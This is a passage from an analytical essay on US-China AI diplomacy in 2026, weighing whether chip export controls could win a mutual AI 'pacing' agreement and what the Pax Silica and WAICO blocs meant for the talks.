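| Exchange of testing methods (November 2026) | Bessent, as an expectation | Not in Xinhua's Shenzhen account | Only in his speech | The officials involved would know what they received |
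| "Minimum guardrails" (November 2026) | BigGo Finance, without naming a source | Not in Xinhua's account | No known text | Impossible until someone says what they are |
| Humans involved in major military actions (November 2026) | Bessent, on television | Not in Xinhua's account | No known text | Hardly at all from outside |

### Can denying chips win an agreement?

None of these commitments would slow AI down. Salib and Simon Goldstein, writing for the legal site Lawfare in October 2026, want a deal that would, and propose to "trade throttling for pacing". As I read this, Washington would threaten to hold back China's AI development, most obviously by withholding chips, and would drop the threat if both countries accepted limits.

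Even a slowdown that looks equal could leave China permanently in second place, a position it is expected to refuse. Suppose Chinese models are six months behind American ones and both countries agree to halve their speed. The gap in capability stays the same, but China now needs a year to reach the level that American models have today, so the American lead in time has doubled. Under a shared limit on capability, by contrast, American developers would reach the limit first and stop, and Chinese developers would catch up six months later.

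In September both governments agreed to base their relationship on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi then said fairness means "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage" and reciprocity means neither side stands above the other. Washington hasn't adopted these definitions, but they make it hard for Chinese officials to accept second place in a pacing deal like Amodei's, which American companies would follow only as far as their lead allowed.

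A threat to withhold chips could change Beijing's choice by making it worse off without a deal. China has little reason to accept limits if it can expect to catch up without a deal, but equal limits look attractive if it expects to fall further behind. For the threat to work, losing the chips must hurt China, Washington must be willing to withhold them, and Beijing must believe that agreeing would end the pressure.

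In the CNBC interview, Bessent said that the H200 was still the best Nvidia chip China could buy under licence, and that there had been few Chinese orders for it. He attributed this to China's efforts to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. Beijing had itself restricted imports of the H200, so weak orders don't show that Chinese developers have enough chips. But the restrictions also mean that Washington can't gain much by threatening to withhold the chip.

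The limits on rented computing power may be a better test, because Chinese companies can't quickly replace the foreign data centres they use. If the new rules work, they should hurt these companies more than losing the H200 would. Asia Times (2026) reports a consensus among Chinese commentators that further curbs will only spur Chinese companies on. These commentators have an interest in discouraging new controls, but Beijing's choice on the H200 is consistent with their view.

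The leverage therefore probably shrinks as Chinese chips improve, so supporters of Salib's plan should want Washington to make the offer soon.

Washington has imposed export controls often enough to make its threats credible, but it also loosened them in December 2025, and Bessent says the United States wants to reduce its risks without cutting economic ties. China can retaliate, as it did with its rare-earth rules of October 2025. China suspended those rules in a deal in which Washington suspended a rule extending export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. A White House fact sheet from May 2026 still lists shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium among the problems China had promised to address.

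That exchange is the best evidence that threats to withhold technology can produce a deal. Each side gave up a restriction because the other did, which is roughly what Salib and Goldstein want. But both governments could see whether licences were arriving and shipments moving, and either could restore its restriction within days. A pacing deal would be much harder to check, and a country that lost a year of AI progress while its rival cheated could not get the year back. The deal also shows that both sides have leverage, since China's threat moved Washington.

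The case is weakest so far on whether agreeing would end the pressure. I have found no sign that Washington offered to relax the November limits in return for anything. Bessent praised Trump's "very firm line" on chips and said American companies had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The November limits may still slow China's military, but they are not a bargaining tool unless Washington offers to ease them.

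The way the talks began offers a little more evidence about leverage. Washington, the side with the chips, proposed the alert system in September. In the American account, US strength brought China to the table, but Chinese state media and commentators said nearly the opposite. According to Asia Times, they said the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, especially after Beijing formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in Shanghai in July. The dates don't support this, because Trump and Xi had already agreed to talk in May. Pax Silica existed by then, so the dates are consistent with the American account but don't confirm it.

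### Three explanations of the record

Rival groups did not prevent agreement between Washington and Beijing altogether, at least in these months. If they had, talks should have broken down or shrunk as the groups grew. China has cut off talks in protest before, as in July 2024, when it suspended nuclear arms control discussions with Washington over American arms sales to Taiwan. In the week before the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026, it had both the San Francisco Declaration and new chip limits to object to, but the meeting went ahead.

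It could still be true that rivalry lets the two governments talk but keeps them from making demanding commitments. The commitments of 2026 certainly demanded little, but so did those of 2024, before either group existed. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the new chip limits, along with the unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington, as threats to the détente. The damage may therefore come later, and the cause could be the chip limits, which Washington imposed on its own, rather than the groups.

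If the leverage explanation is right, pressure should have won concessions that China had refused before. Beijing did accept an American proposal for an incident channel and, according to Bessent, extended the promise about nuclear weapons to other major military actions. Both seem to be minor concessions, because Chinese officials have been calling for human control of AI and international cooperation on its risks since 2023. China has not agreed to limits on its own developers, which would be a real concession.

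The groups may also make little difference. If so, the two governments would have made the same kind of promises as in 2024, for their own reasons and without involving the groups. This explanation fits the evidence best. Neither Pax Silica nor WAICO has any part in the dialogue or the incident channel, and most of the promises resemble the earlier ones. The channel is new, but the summer's accidents explain it more simply than either group does. A warmer relationship between the two leaders may also have helped. But the explanation that the groups matter little has an advantage over the others, because it predicts so little that almost any modest agreement would fit it.

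Seven months and three summits provide too little evidence to settle the question. WAICO did not yet exist in law, Pax Silica had no joint export controls, and no one has publicly reported using the incident channel. The evidence so far comes from a period when both groups did very little. A serious accident in a Chinese laboratory would be more informative, because Beijing would have to decide whether to warn Washington. An American offer to ease chip limits in return for limits on both countries' frontier models would also be more informative, because it would test Salib's idea directly.

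Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters expects them to discuss the unfinished tariff cuts and the trade truce, which Ng says runs until 10 January 2027. George Chen of the Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that starting there could build trust. The United States, which is hosting the summit and will hand the G20 presidency to Burnham, has asked the G20 not to govern AI.
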